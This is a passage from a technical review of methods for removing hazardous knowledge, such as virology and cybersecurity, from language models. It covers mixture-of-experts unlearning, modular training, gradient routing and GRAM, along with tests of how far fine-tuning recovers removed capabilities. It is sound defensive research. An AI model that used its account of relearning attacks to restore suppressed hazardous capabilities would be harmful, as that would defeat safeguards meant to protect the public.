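| Soft | All that were active | 26 | 47 | 7 points |
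| Hard | One | 27 | 60 | 7 points |
| Hard | All that were active | 24 | 65 | 3 points |

With the soft constraint, changing more experts lowered general knowledge by 11 points and removed hardly any more residual knowledge. With the hard constraint, changing more experts preserved more general knowledge and cut the regained accuracy by more than half. This would explain why Zhuang and colleagues found that one expert worked best, since they tested larger groups without reliably holding the routing steady. But TRACE also changed many experts successfully without GRIP's constraint. Leaving most experts alone and giving the rest adequate retain data may be enough.

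The researchers deliberately matched the WMDP scores in the table, so they are nearly the same in all four conditions. A developer who looked only at those scores could not tell the model that regained 8 points from the one that regained 3. Changing one expert can be enough to pass the usual test. The residual-knowledge check suggests that changing more experts erases more knowledge, but the evidence is a difference of four points in one model.

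### What forgetting reveals about where knowledge is stored

Changing one expert can stop a model from answering questions without removing the knowledge behind the answers. If training makes that expert's output large and disruptive on virology text, later layers may be unable to use the virology knowledge stored in their weights, even though those weights are unchanged. RMU is especially likely to work this way because it explicitly pushes hidden states in a random direction. Any expert that is active on the forget text could cause this disruption, which would explain why a random expert worked about as well as the chosen one on DeepSeek's hazardous-knowledge test, and why experts in five different layers were almost interchangeable.

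The results for well-known people also fit this account. The forget set described 100 people, and one expert in one layer is unlikely to have held all the facts about them. Yet changing a single DeepSeek expert by gradient ascent lowered the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 0.54 to 0.00. A model that had never read about these people would probably have got some words right by guessing, so the score of zero suggests that the expert's new output was interfering with the answers.

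We can directly test whether unlearning changes the weights that hold the knowledge only if we know which weights those are. So in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) controlled which weights were updated as they continued training dense models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers. They divided the people into six groups and let each group's details update only its own randomly chosen 5 per cent of the eligible weights. They then used three groups as the forget set and the other three as the retain set.

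Localisation precision here is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. A weight's score reflects how much unlearning changed it or reversed its earlier training. A method that ignores location scores 0.5. In the smaller model, a variant of NPO suppressed the email addresses almost as well as a method that was given the correct weights in advance. The variant's localisation precision was 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the informed method. Two methods designed to find the relevant weights before changing them did no better than 0.515. A method can therefore score well on forgetting without locating where the knowledge is stored.

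The setting differs from an MoE model. The chosen weights were scattered randomly across the network, which would not happen in ordinary training, and the facts were isolated personal details rather than a skill. A whole expert may be easier to find than scattered weights. However, Boglioni and colleagues raise an objection that applies equally to SEUF and TRACE. If a method uses routing statistics to decide where knowledge is stored, agreement with those statistics cannot confirm that the decision was right. Confirming it requires an independent reference, which no one has for a capability that an MoE model learned during ordinary training.

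The best available evidence suggests that hazardous knowledge is spread widely across experts. After Jin and colleagues deleted the experts they had added for hazardous biology, Intern-S2 and two other models still scored 63 to 70 per cent on the biosecurity questions. Applying RMU to some of the remaining experts lowered the scores by another 30.5 to 36.6 points. A single expert chosen by affinity in an ordinary model is therefore unlikely to contain all the hazardous knowledge.

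## Training a model so that experts group by subject without labels

SEUF, GRIP and TRACE work on models whose ordinary training has already spread knowledge across many experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min instead changed the training so that knowledge of each subject collects in a group of experts that can run without the others. The Allen Institute for AI released their model, EMO, on 8 May 2026. EMO's training uses no subject labels, only the boundaries between documents, on the assumption that most documents stick to one subject. The main aim was to save memory, so that a user who needs only medical knowledge could load only the medical experts.

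### Document expert pools

An ordinary router picks experts for each token separately. During training, EMO's router first picks a pool of experts for the whole document, and every token then has to use experts from that pool. Each layer does this in four steps:

1. The router gives every token its usual shares over all the routed experts.
2. The layer averages the shares over the document and keeps the $d$ experts with the highest averages as the pool.
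3. It sets every other expert's share to zero and rescales the remaining shares so that they sum to one.
4. Each token uses the $k$ experts with the highest rescaled shares, plus the shared expert.

If $p_{t,i}$ is the share that token $t$ gives expert $i$, and the document has $T$ tokens, the pool $\mathcal{P}$ and the rescaled shares $\hat{p}_{t,i}$ are

$$\mathcal{P} = \text{Top-}d\left( \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t \right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \hat{p}_{t,i} = \frac{p_{t,i}}{\sum_{j \in \mathcal{P}} p_{t,j}} \;\text{ for } i \in \mathcal{P}$$

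Suppose a layer has five routed experts and uses two per token, and a document consists of the words "The virus infects cells".

| Token | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| virus | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| infects | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| cells | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.175 |

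With $d = 3$, the pool is A, B and E. The last three words use A and B, as they would in an ordinary model. "The" would normally go to E and D, but D is outside the pool, so it goes to E and B, with rescaled shares of about 0.62 and 0.23. B is therefore trained to handle "the" in text about viruses. With $d = 2$, A and B would process every word.

Over many documents, each group of experts should learn its subject along with the grammar and everyday vocabulary that the subject needs, so it can work alone. Deleting one group should also do less damage to the model's other abilities, because the remaining groups have their own copies of those general skills.

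The pool size $d$ controls how strict the rule is. If $d$ equals $k$, all tokens in a document use the same experts, and if $d$ equals the number of routed experts, the model is an ordinary MoE. In a smaller training run, Wang and colleagues first fixed $d$ at 32. The model scored 36.6 per cent on MMLU with 32 experts per layer but 33.6 per cent with all of them. They then drew $d$ at random for each document, from 8 to the full number of experts. This raised the full model's score to 38.1 per cent and the score with 8 experts from 29.6 to 33.7 per cent.

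Load balancing over only a few documents at a time works against the pools, because it spreads each document over all the experts, and training under both pressures was unstable. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how often the router used each expert across all the batches that different processors handled at the same time:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \frac{1}{G} \sum_{g=1}^{G} n \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bar{f}_i \, P_i^{g}$$

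Here $G$ is the number of batches, $P_i^g$ is the average share that the router gives expert $i$ in batch $g$, and $\bar{f}_i$ is the expert's use across all batches. Falke and colleagues found with eight languages that this wider balancing allows experts to specialise.

### Keeping only a subject's experts

EMO has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of which are active for any one token. Each layer has 127 routed experts and one shared expert, and each token uses 8. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, plus 50 billion in a final phase. They also trained an ordinary MoE model with the same architecture on the same data.

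With all experts available, the pools lowered average scores only slightly. EMO averaged 63.1 per cent across nine multiple-choice tests, compared with 63.9 for the ordinary model, and 57.9 against 59.7 across five tests that require written answers. It scored slightly higher on MMLU (42.8 against 42.4) and slightly lower on MMLU-Pro (18.5 against 19.3). The largest relative loss was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 12.0 against 13.9.

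For the keep-only tests, Wang and colleagues divided MMLU into 16 subject categories, such as physics, health and history. For each category, they ranked the experts in each layer by their average routing share on sample questions and kept only the top ones. A single prompt containing a few worked examples was enough to choose a good set. With a quarter of the experts kept, EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy and the ordinary model lost roughly 10. With an eighth kept, the losses rose to about 3 points for EMO and roughly 15 for the ordinary model. On MMLU, a 15-point loss would leave the ordinary model close to guessing.

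The table shows EMO's scores, in per cent, without further training. It also includes a model trained as an ordinary MoE for the first trillion tokens and with document pools only for the final 50 billion.

| Experts kept in each layer | EMO, MMLU | EMO, GSM8K | Pools added late, MMLU | Pools added late, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 128 | 42.8 | 12.0 | 42.3 | 13.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 11.0 | 41.3 | 12.8 |
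| 32 | 41.4 | 11.7 | 38.8 | 11.3 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 12.2 | 35.4 | 9.9 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 6.9 | 32.1 | 7.3 |

Random guessing on MMLU scores 25 per cent, so the full EMO is only 17.8 points above chance. Keeping 32 experts loses 8 per cent of that margin, keeping 16 loses 16 per cent, and keeping 8 loses 38 per cent. These models are weak by current standards, and a stronger one might need more of its experts for harder questions.

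The choice of experts matters, because performance fell quickly towards chance as randomly chosen sets shrank. Easy-EP, the selection method that Dong and colleagues used on DeepSeek-R1, worked about as well for EMO as ranking experts by routing share. In the ordinary model, it helped when many experts remained but did not stop performance from collapsing when few did. On MMLU's miscellaneous "other" category, EMO's small sets scored below models of the same size trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues left this category out of their averages because it isn't a single subject. They take the low scores as a sign that the groups hold localised abilities, which is reasonable, since a small group that could answer questions about anything would not be specialised.

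Ordinary MoE models don't always collapse when they lose most of their experts. DeepSeek-R1 lost only about four points on competition mathematics when it kept only a quarter of its experts, perhaps partly because it is far larger. Zhou and colleagues kept the most important 75 per cent of expert neurons in six ordinary models, choosing them for several subjects at once, and preserved 91 to 98 per cent of the original performance on average.

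*UMoE* (2026) describes a way to use this spare capacity. The method replaces the half of the experts that matter least for a subject with slightly altered copies of the others, then trains the model on that subject. The average score rose by 4.78 points when experts were chosen by how often the router used them, by 5.16 when they were chosen by a measure combining routing weight with output size, and by 2.54 when they were chosen by output size alone. Usage therefore helps identify which experts to keep and copy before training on a subject, although Engmann, Adriano and Giese found that it poorly predicts what the model loses when an expert is removed.

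### Subjects in place of word classes

To see how EMO divides tokens among its experts, Wang and colleagues took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 training documents and sorted them into 32 clusters by the router's shares for each token. An AI model then wrote a short description of each cluster. The clusters corresponded to subjects such as health, news reporting, and US politics and elections in EMO, but to kinds of words such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles in the ordinary model. In one example, almost every token of a health article falls into EMO's health cluster, while the ordinary model's largest cluster for the same text is possessives and definite articles.

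EMO's training pushes the tokens of a document towards the same experts, so they share a cluster, as expected. Different documents on the same subject also cluster together, which is stronger evidence that the experts group by subject, because the training rule does not require two health articles to use the same pool of experts. This grouping appears early in a document. First tokens form a cluster of their own, but after the second token the pattern of experts often stays stable for the rest of the document.

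Wang and colleagues also compared expert use across 24 kinds of web page defined by other researchers, using 20 million documents. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same relative use of every expert, most pairs of page kinds scored above 0.6 in the ordinary model and below 0.4 in EMO. The separation was clearest in the later layers, while the early layers of both models showed little division by subject. A developer who wanted to isolate one subject would therefore find few experts in the early layers used only for that subject.

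The clusters are also broad. One labelled "health, medical and wellness" could cover diet advice, vaccine research and dangerous viruses.

### Would deleting the group remove the subject?

In *Are Mixture-of-Experts Modular?*, an invited talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference, Min defined a functionally modular model as one whose expert subsets can be used independently. EMO largely meets that definition. Deleting a subset removes a capability only if the subset is also necessary for that capability.

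None of the EMO experiments, including those in the appendices, deletes a subject's experts and measures what the remaining ones can do. Wang and colleagues present excluding experts, like monitoring, only as a future direction. They suggest switching off the experts for gambling or adult content in applications for children, and making biomedical experts available only under certain conditions. The later deletion tests by Salomone and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues, and Jin and colleagues used other models.

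The sizes of the expert sets imply some overlap. With 32 experts for each of the 16 MMLU categories, the sets have 512 places in total, but a layer has only 127 routed experts, so an average expert must belong to about four sets. Deleting the 32 experts kept for health would also remove experts from other subjects' sets. With 8 experts per category, the sets would need only 128 places and could be almost separate, but at that size EMO loses 6.7 points on MMLU, so part of each subject must lie outside its set.

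The random pool size also spreads knowledge across experts. When $d$ is drawn uniformly from 8 to 127, more than half of all documents have pools of at least 64 experts. A virology paper with a pool of that size can train many experts outside the small group that a developer would later identify. News reports and novels also mention viruses, and their pools may consist mainly of experts for news and fiction. The training rule never removes what experts learn from such documents.

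The experiment with late pools is another reason for caution. After a final phase that made up less than 5 per cent of training, the model lost only 3.5 points on MMLU with 32 experts, compared with more than 10 for the ordinary model. So short a phase probably taught groups of experts to work without the others, rather than moving most of the model's knowledge, and much of the same knowledge remained outside those groups. If so, a model can improve on keep-only tests without its subjects becoming any easier to remove.

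Some evidence suggests that deleting a subject's experts would weaken the model's knowledge of that subject. EMO uses quite different experts for different kinds of web page, so the experts left after a deletion would have had less training on the deleted subject than those in an ordinary model. EMO also fails when it keeps only a random quarter of its experts, which suggests that subject knowledge isn't stored everywhere. But keeping a random quarter breaks up every group, and the model may fail because it can no longer handle language properly. Deleting one group would leave most of the others intact.

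Wang and colleagues released the training code and both models, EMO and the matched ordinary one, so other researchers could run the kind of ablation test that Salomone and colleagues used. Comparing the two models would show whether the pools make subjects easier to remove or only easier to keep.

Any such deletion would leave the shared expert in place, but EMO may not need one. In the smaller run with $d$ fixed at 32, a version without a shared expert scored slightly higher on MMLU with 8, 16, 32 or 64 experts, but 1.7 points lower with all experts. After fine-tuning, the two versions scored within half a point of each other at every size. A developer who cared more about removal than about a small loss in performance could leave out the shared expert.

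A preliminary test also raises doubts about how independent the groups are. Wang and colleagues took 32 experts out of EMO, trained them further, and put them back. The full model improved, but it did not perform as well as the 32 experts running alone. The other experts, or the router's choices among them, evidently still affected the result.

### Rewarding confident routing

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, had already tried to produce modules from unlabelled text. Their training loss rewards mutual information between tokens and experts, which is high when knowing the token tells you a lot about which expert will process it. In simplified form, they minimise

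$$L_{\text{MI}} = -H(m) + \frac{1}{|X|} \sum_{x \in X} H(m \mid x)$$

where $X$ is the set of tokens in a batch, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution is spread. The first term rewards even use of the experts over the whole batch. The second rewards a confident choice for each token.

With two experts, a router that splits every token equally between them gets a loss of 0, because the two terms cancel. A router that sends every token to the same expert also gets 0. The loss falls to its minimum, −0.69, when the router sends half of the tokens entirely to one expert and the other half entirely to the other. But the loss doesn't depend on which tokens go to which expert, so separating nouns from other words gives the same loss as separating medicine from law, if each expert gets half of the tokens. *Mod-Squad* (2022), an earlier method for image tasks, avoids this problem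 by using labelled tasks in place of tokens.

Shen and colleagues trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens. Expert use varied more between kinds of text than it did in a model with a standard balancing loss, and similar kinds used similar experts. Their design also divides the attention layers into modules for the router to choose between, so modules could be deleted from parts of the network that EMO shares across all subjects.

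To make a smaller model for programming, the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model further on Python code with an added penalty on $H(m)$, which concentrated the computation in fewer modules. They could then remove 40 to 50 per cent of the parameters without lowering its score on HumanEval. This shows that training on one subject can make other modules unnecessary for that subject, but not that the original training had put programming in separate modules, because the extra training taught the remaining modules more Python and steered the router towards them.

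When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, their version did no better than an ordinary MoE model, and its performance fell sharply with fewer than 40 per cent of its experts. They consider this consistent with the original results. Document boundaries apparently provide information about a text's subject that confident routing alone does not provide.

A newer router also makes experts more distinct without dividing them by subject. *Beyond Magnitude* (2026) proposes scoring each expert by how much better it matches the current token than it matches a running reference state, which represents what tokens have in common. The experts specialised more strictly by syntax than those of an ordinary router, but this sharper division, between verbs and nouns for example, does not help with removing a subject such as virology.

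### Experts with roles chosen in advance

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) gave experts their roles by hand and then used ordinary training to develop those roles. They divided the layers of an existing language model into four experts, named Language, Logic, Social and World after networks in the human brain. They first trained only the experts, on a small curated dataset that gave each one a starting role. Then they froze the experts and trained the router on the same data. Finally, they trained the whole model on a large general instruction dataset.

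People therefore partly assigned the roles of these modules by choosing the number of experts, their names and the examples that started their specialisation. Only in the last stage was training free to change how the experts divided the work. After that stage, social examples still went mainly to the Social expert and arithmetic to the Logic expert.

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* includes the kind of test that EMO lacks. In Llama-based models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, removing the Logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the Social expert slightly raised them. On broader tests, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others on several. Logic is much broader than a hazardous capability, so a developer who removed the Logic expert would lose most of the model's mathematical ability along with any dangerous reasoning that expert supported.

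AlKhamissi and colleagues also checked the experts' roles with tests that neuroscientists use to locate brain networks, looking for the model's neurons that responded most selectively. The results were mixed. In an earlier version of the work, the test for reasoning about other people's thoughts did not pick out the Social expert, and they thought the test dataset was probably too small.

### Very small experts

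Another approach is to make each expert so simple that it has little room for unrelated material. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, every expert reads one direction in the hidden state $h$ and writes one direction back:

$$\Delta h = \sum_{i \in K} w_i \, u_i \, \sigma(v_i \cdot h)$$

Here $K$ is the set of selected experts, $w_i$ is the router's weight for expert $i$, $v_i$ is the direction the expert reads, $u_i$ is the direction it writes, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function. The router places tokens and experts in a shared 64-dimensional space and picks the experts at the smallest angle to the token, so an expert's position indicates what kind of token it will receive.

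Even so, most experts did not specialise. Ternovtsii and Bilak looked at the ten words that each of the model's 8,192 experts promoted most. About 15 per cent of the experts had a single clear theme, such as European capitals or words for time order, and 65 per cent were moderately mixed.

The researchers then blocked single experts and measured the effect on suitable prompts. Blocking an expert for time words lowered their probability by 33.7 per cent, and blocking one for place words lowered theirs by 23.2 per cent. Blocking random experts had no effect, but this is a weak comparison because each layer uses about 12 of its 1,024 experts for a token, so a random expert would rarely have been active. For number words and for connectives such as "moreover", blocking the supposed specialist changed almost nothing, because the router seldom selected it on the test prompts.

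Blocking the time expert together with its 99 nearest neighbours lowered the probability of time words by 33.4 per cent, no more than blocking it alone. About two thirds of the model's tendency to produce time words must therefore have come from other parts of the network. The expert had a real and fairly specific effect, but the model could still produce time words without it.

Rewriting an expert had a larger effect than blocking it. When Ternovtsii and Bilak replaced the direction that the place expert writes, the probability of place words fell by 45.8 per cent, with no change on control prompts. A rewritten expert stays active and can push the model toward a different output, as an expert altered by unlearning can. Experts with an ordinary router could be steered in a similar way, so the geometric router mainly makes the experts easier to interpret. The model has fewer than 85 million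 parameters and was trained only on Wikipedia text, and the tests measured next-word prediction rather than a skill such as planning an experiment.

A LessWrong exposition of *Monet* describes a much finer division, with about 250,000 experts per layer. It reports that developers can remove abilities such as Python programming, biology or toxic language without harming performance in other areas. With so many experts, even a rare subject could have its own under load balancing. But the time-word experiment shows that much of an ability can remain after its most obvious experts are removed.

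## Assigning capabilities to removable modules with labelled data

A developer who knows in advance which capabilities are sensitive can try to confine them to modules by labelling the training data and using the labels to choose which parameters learn from which text. Some of a capability may still end up outside its module, especially if labels are missing or wrong.

### One expert per domain

*DEMix Layers* used eight labels, one for each domain of training text, such as court opinions, medical papers or Reddit comments. During training, all of a document's tokens went to the expert matching its label in each layer, so the model needed neither a learned router nor a load-balancing loss. For text without a label, the method estimated how likely each domain was from how well each expert had predicted the text so far, and used those estimates to mix the experts.

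Removal worked better for some domains than for others. Deleting the legal expert raised perplexity on court opinions from 8.9 to 20.9, close to the 22.7 of a model trained without them. Deleting the medical expert raised perplexity on medical papers from 12.4 to only 18.6, compared with 21.9 for a model trained without them. Measured by perplexity, about a third of what the model had gained from the medical papers remained. Some of it may have been in the attention layers and word embeddings, which are trained on every domain. *DEMix Layers* warns that, because of these shared parameters, deleting an expert doesn't guarantee forgetting.

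*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by freezing everything that the domains share. Each owner of a private dataset starts from the same public model and trains a new expert and its row of router weights alongside the frozen public expert. Stacking these rows produces a router for the combined model without any joint training. When the new experts were trained without the public expert alongside them, the average test score fell from 46.7 to 38.8. The largest version combined the public expert with seven others and had 37 billion parameters.

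Deleting an expert and its router row removes everything the model learned from that expert's dataset, because training on that dataset changed no other part of the model. (An optional step that tunes the router on similar public text weakens this slightly.) However, the capability may remain if the model can also learn it from the rest of the training data. Shi and colleagues took news articles out of the public data and used them to train a news expert. Deleting that expert lowered the score for writing news and barely affected other tasks. But the public model, which had not trained on those articles, scored 76.0 for writing news, compared with 77.7 for the news expert alone. The gap was much larger in mathematics, where the public model scored 8.2 and the mathematics expert 53.1.

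### Gradient routing

DEMix and FlexOlmo rely on labels to keep sensitive text away from the general parameters, so unlabelled virology papers would train those parameters. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a method that works better when labels are missing. The whole network processes every input, but the label determines which parts are trained on it.

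Gradient routing applies a mask at each step of the backward calculation that produces the gradients:

$$\frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} v} = \sum_{u} \alpha_{(v,u)} \, \frac{\tilde{\partial} L}{\tilde{\partial} u} \, \frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $v$ is a point in the network, and the sum covers every later point $u$ that $v$ feeds into. A mask value $\alpha$ of 1 gives ordinary training, and 0 stops the learning signal. The values can differ for every piece of text, and they don't affect the model's output.

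Cloud and colleagues tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands, about a fifth of the total. They added neurons to some layers and trained the model so that selected words in the forget set updated mainly those neurons. They then deleted the neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on stories outside the forget set to repair the damage.

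When every forget story was labelled, data filtering, which leaves the unwanted material out of training, was the most robust to retraining. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the capability than filtering did, and its advantage remained after the researchers retrained the models on 64 forget stories. Gradient routing also made the model worse on retain stories, and this harm grew with the amount of routed text. A DEMix-style model failed as soon as labels were missing. Deleting its forget expert made it better at predicting forget stories, because the other expert had learned from a much larger set of stories that included the unlabelled ones.

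In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, researchers routed 20 tokens, such as "virus", "PCR" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons was not selective at first, raising the error by 1.94 nats on ordinary web text and 1.69 on hazardous biology text. After the model was briefly retrained on web text to repair the damage, and then on two hazardous biology texts, its error was still 0.18 nats higher on biology but only 0.03 higher on web text. The biology figure barely changed when the researchers excluded the 20 routed tokens from the calculation, so the neurons had learned more than those words.

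### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed where the masks apply. The original method blocked the learning signal at certain neurons in a few layers. This also distorted the signal for earlier layers, and it let forget text update both the unmasked layers and some weights in the masked ones. Selective gradient masking calculates all the gradients normally, then discards those for the weights it protects. It reserves some weights in every layer for the forget set and treats three kinds of text differently:

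| Training text | Parts of the network that run | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as forget | All | Forget weights only |
| Labelled as retain | All except the forget weights | Retain weights only |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

The middle row gives the model practice at working without the forget weights, so deleting them later does less damage.

To measure how much of the forget set reached the other weights, Shilov and colleagues trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. They left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. After deleting the forget weights, they worked out how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to see to predict Spanish equally well. Leakage is that number divided by the number of unlabelled Spanish tokens. In one run the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens and ended up with as much Spanish as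 an ordinary model learns from 965,000:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. Larger models leaked less, which is encouraging, but the models ranged only from 8 to 64 million parameters.

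Shilov and colleagues ran a more realistic test using Wikipedia and a model with 254 million parameters. The forget set was every article that Wikipedia's classifier labelled as biology. They compared their method with a weak filter, which left out biology, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much less training an ordinary model would need to reach the same error.

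| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |

The negative figures arise because the training time saved by filtering went to other subjects. Masking removed the most biology. It did less damage to neighbouring subjects than the strict filter, but much more than the weak one. Some of that damage is inevitable, because articles on medicine contain a lot of biology.

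Shilov and colleagues also tested relearning by fine-tuning each model on forget-type data and measuring how fast the capability returned. The masked model needed 350 steps to predict biology as well as an ordinary model. The strictly filtered model also needed 350, the weakly filtered one 325, and a model unlearned with RMU only 50. Because the masked model was slightly worse on general subjects, they repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match it. The masked model then took about as long as the weakly filtered one, but its error fell faster at first. Some of the biology may therefore have been easier to recover than the total number of steps suggests.

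The method is less suitable for anyone who wants to keep the capability for some users, because the model was poor at biology even before the deletion. It did only as well as an ordinary model given 85 per cent less training. Looser masks and more forget neurons reduced this gap to 30 per cent, but they also reduced the gap after deletion from 99 to 88 per cent, which means more of the capability remained.

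### How GRAM trains a core and its modules

Roland and colleagues designed gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) to produce modules that are useful when switched on and take their capability with them when switched off. In each layer of a dense network, GRAM keeps a large feed-forward network, the core, and adds one small module per sensitive domain. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i \, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

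where $E_1$ is the core, $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules, and $m_i$ is 1 if a part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. GRAM has no learned router. During training, the label on each batch and a few fixed probabilities set the switches, and afterwards the developer sets them for each user.

- In a batch of general text, the core runs and learns. With probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns.
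- In a batch from a sensitive domain, the core and that domain's module both run. The module always learns. The core, along with the attention layers and embeddings, learns only with probability $p_{\text{as}}$.

If $p_{\text{as}}$ is 0.5, the virology module learns from every virology batch and the shared parameters learn from about half of them. A third setting controls how often each domain's data appear.

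### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues convert prediction errors into a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training after which it had the same error. They record how an ordinary model's error on a domain falls during training and fit the curve

$$L(s) = A \, (s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

where $s$ is the number of training steps and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted numbers. They then run the curve backwards to find the step at which the ordinary model had the modified model's error, and divide it by the step that corresponds to the ordinary model's final error.

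Suppose an ordinary model finishes with an error of 2.0 on virology, and the model without its virology module has an error of 2.2. If $s_0$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the compute ratio is

$$\left( \frac{2.0}{2.2} \right)^{1/0.1} \approx 0.39$$

The modified model predicts virology text as well as the ordinary one did after 39 per cent of its training. With an $\alpha$ of 0.2, the same two errors would give a ratio of 0.62. A successful method keeps the ratio near 1 for general text and retained domains, and makes it low for removed domains.

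Much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary English and general science, which the core is supposed to keep. A ratio of 0.6 therefore does not mean that the model keeps 60 per cent of its knowledge of virology, and the ratio of a model that never saw virology is a better target than zero.

### Isolation against skill

Experiments with a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories show the trade-off. The stories covered 48 topics, four of which had modules. With $p_{\text{as}}$ at 0, the compute ratio was 0.88 for retained topics and 0.69 for removed ones. With $p_{\text{as}}$ at 1, it rose to 1.04 for retained topics and 0.89 for removed ones. Brief fine-tuning then raised the ratio for removed topics to 0.97, so deleting a module had almost no lasting effect at the setting where modules were most useful.

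The other probability, $p_{\text{cr}}$, keeps the core stable with or without a module. At 0, the core scored 0.98 on general stories when it ran alone and 0.87 with a module switched on, because the modules had never been trained on general stories. At 1, the core scored only 0.79 alone, because it had never been trained without a module. Values in between gave about 0.93 with or without a module.

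With moderate settings, GRAM nearly matched filtering.

| Method | General stories | Retained topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

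Low-rank adapters are small additions to a frozen model, which in this case was trained only on general stories. For each domain, training fits two thin matrices whose product adjusts a large weight matrix. MaxEnt, an unlearning method, trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible on the forget set, but its effect almost disappeared after relearning. DEMix did badly on everything because it has no shared core, so each small domain's expert had to learn the language from very little text.

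### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and 16 billion tokens of general data, made up of educational web text, code and scientific papers. Four sensitive domains added about 40 million tokens each: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and code in Lisp, a rare programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Each module had 49 million parameters, a tenth as many as the core's feed-forward networks. Roland and colleagues included general arXiv papers in the core data so that the modules would not appear specialised just because they had learned what a scientific paper looks like.

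GRAM and the adapters both gave results close to filtering's on general text, retained domains and removed domains. Filtering took five training runs to produce five capability profiles, one with no sensitive domain and four with one each, while GRAM and the adapters each used the compute of a single run to produce all five.

To test relearning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens from each removed domain, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but fine-tuning restored most of what MaxEnt had removed. The test represents an attacker with little data, roughly 1.3 per cent of the amount used to train the module. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the capability even from a filtered model.

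They also tested whether GRAM's advantages come from the type of module. In a smaller model, they gave GRAM low-rank adapters and gave the adapter method GRAM's small feed-forward modules. Neither change made much difference, so the results depend more on when and how the modules learn than on how they are built.

### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

Roland and colleagues then trained models of seven sizes, increasing the amount of data with model size, and kept only general knowledge and virology. As the models grew, the compute ratio for the removed domains fell, before and after relearning. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. The researchers suspect that small models learn mostly general language from any text, which the core learns anyway, while larger models learn more that is specific to a domain and so lose more when that domain is missing.

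At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on virology, the retained domain, was unusually high compared with the trend. In the smaller models, the way the software combined gradients from several batches had weakened the modules' training, and the researchers had compensated by including sensitive text three or four times as often. At 5 billion they fixed the software but kept the extra text, which probably raised the score. A comparison at 200 million parameters supports this explanation, since the fix alone raised the retained score from 0.75 to 1.11 and left the removed score at about 0.7. The two largest sizes also had only one run each.

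An earlier conference abstract by Roland and colleagues reports a score of 30 per cent for removed domains and a maximum model size of 2 billion parameters. It describes a version of the method based on a mixture of experts, so its figures cannot be compared with these.

### When half the labels are missing

Real training data contain too many documents to label them all correctly. Roland and colleagues therefore removed the labels from half of the data used to train models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and the adapter method treated the unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM ran and updated the core and all four modules on it.

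With all four modules switched off, GRAM's compute ratio for the sensitive domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and the adapter method. GRAM scored 0.96 on general text and filtering scored 0.99, so general damage can't explain the difference. To get this result, the researchers had to make each module much smaller, at 1.25 per cent of the ordinary feed-forward network. They tested only the core without its modules, so it is unclear how useful the small modules would be to a vetted user.

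Cloud and colleagues call the proposed explanation absorption. Training on labelled examples first gives a module features that are useful across a whole domain. When the network later trains on an unlabelled virology paper, the module is active and already predicts much of the text well. The rest of the network then has little error to correct, so it learns less virology.

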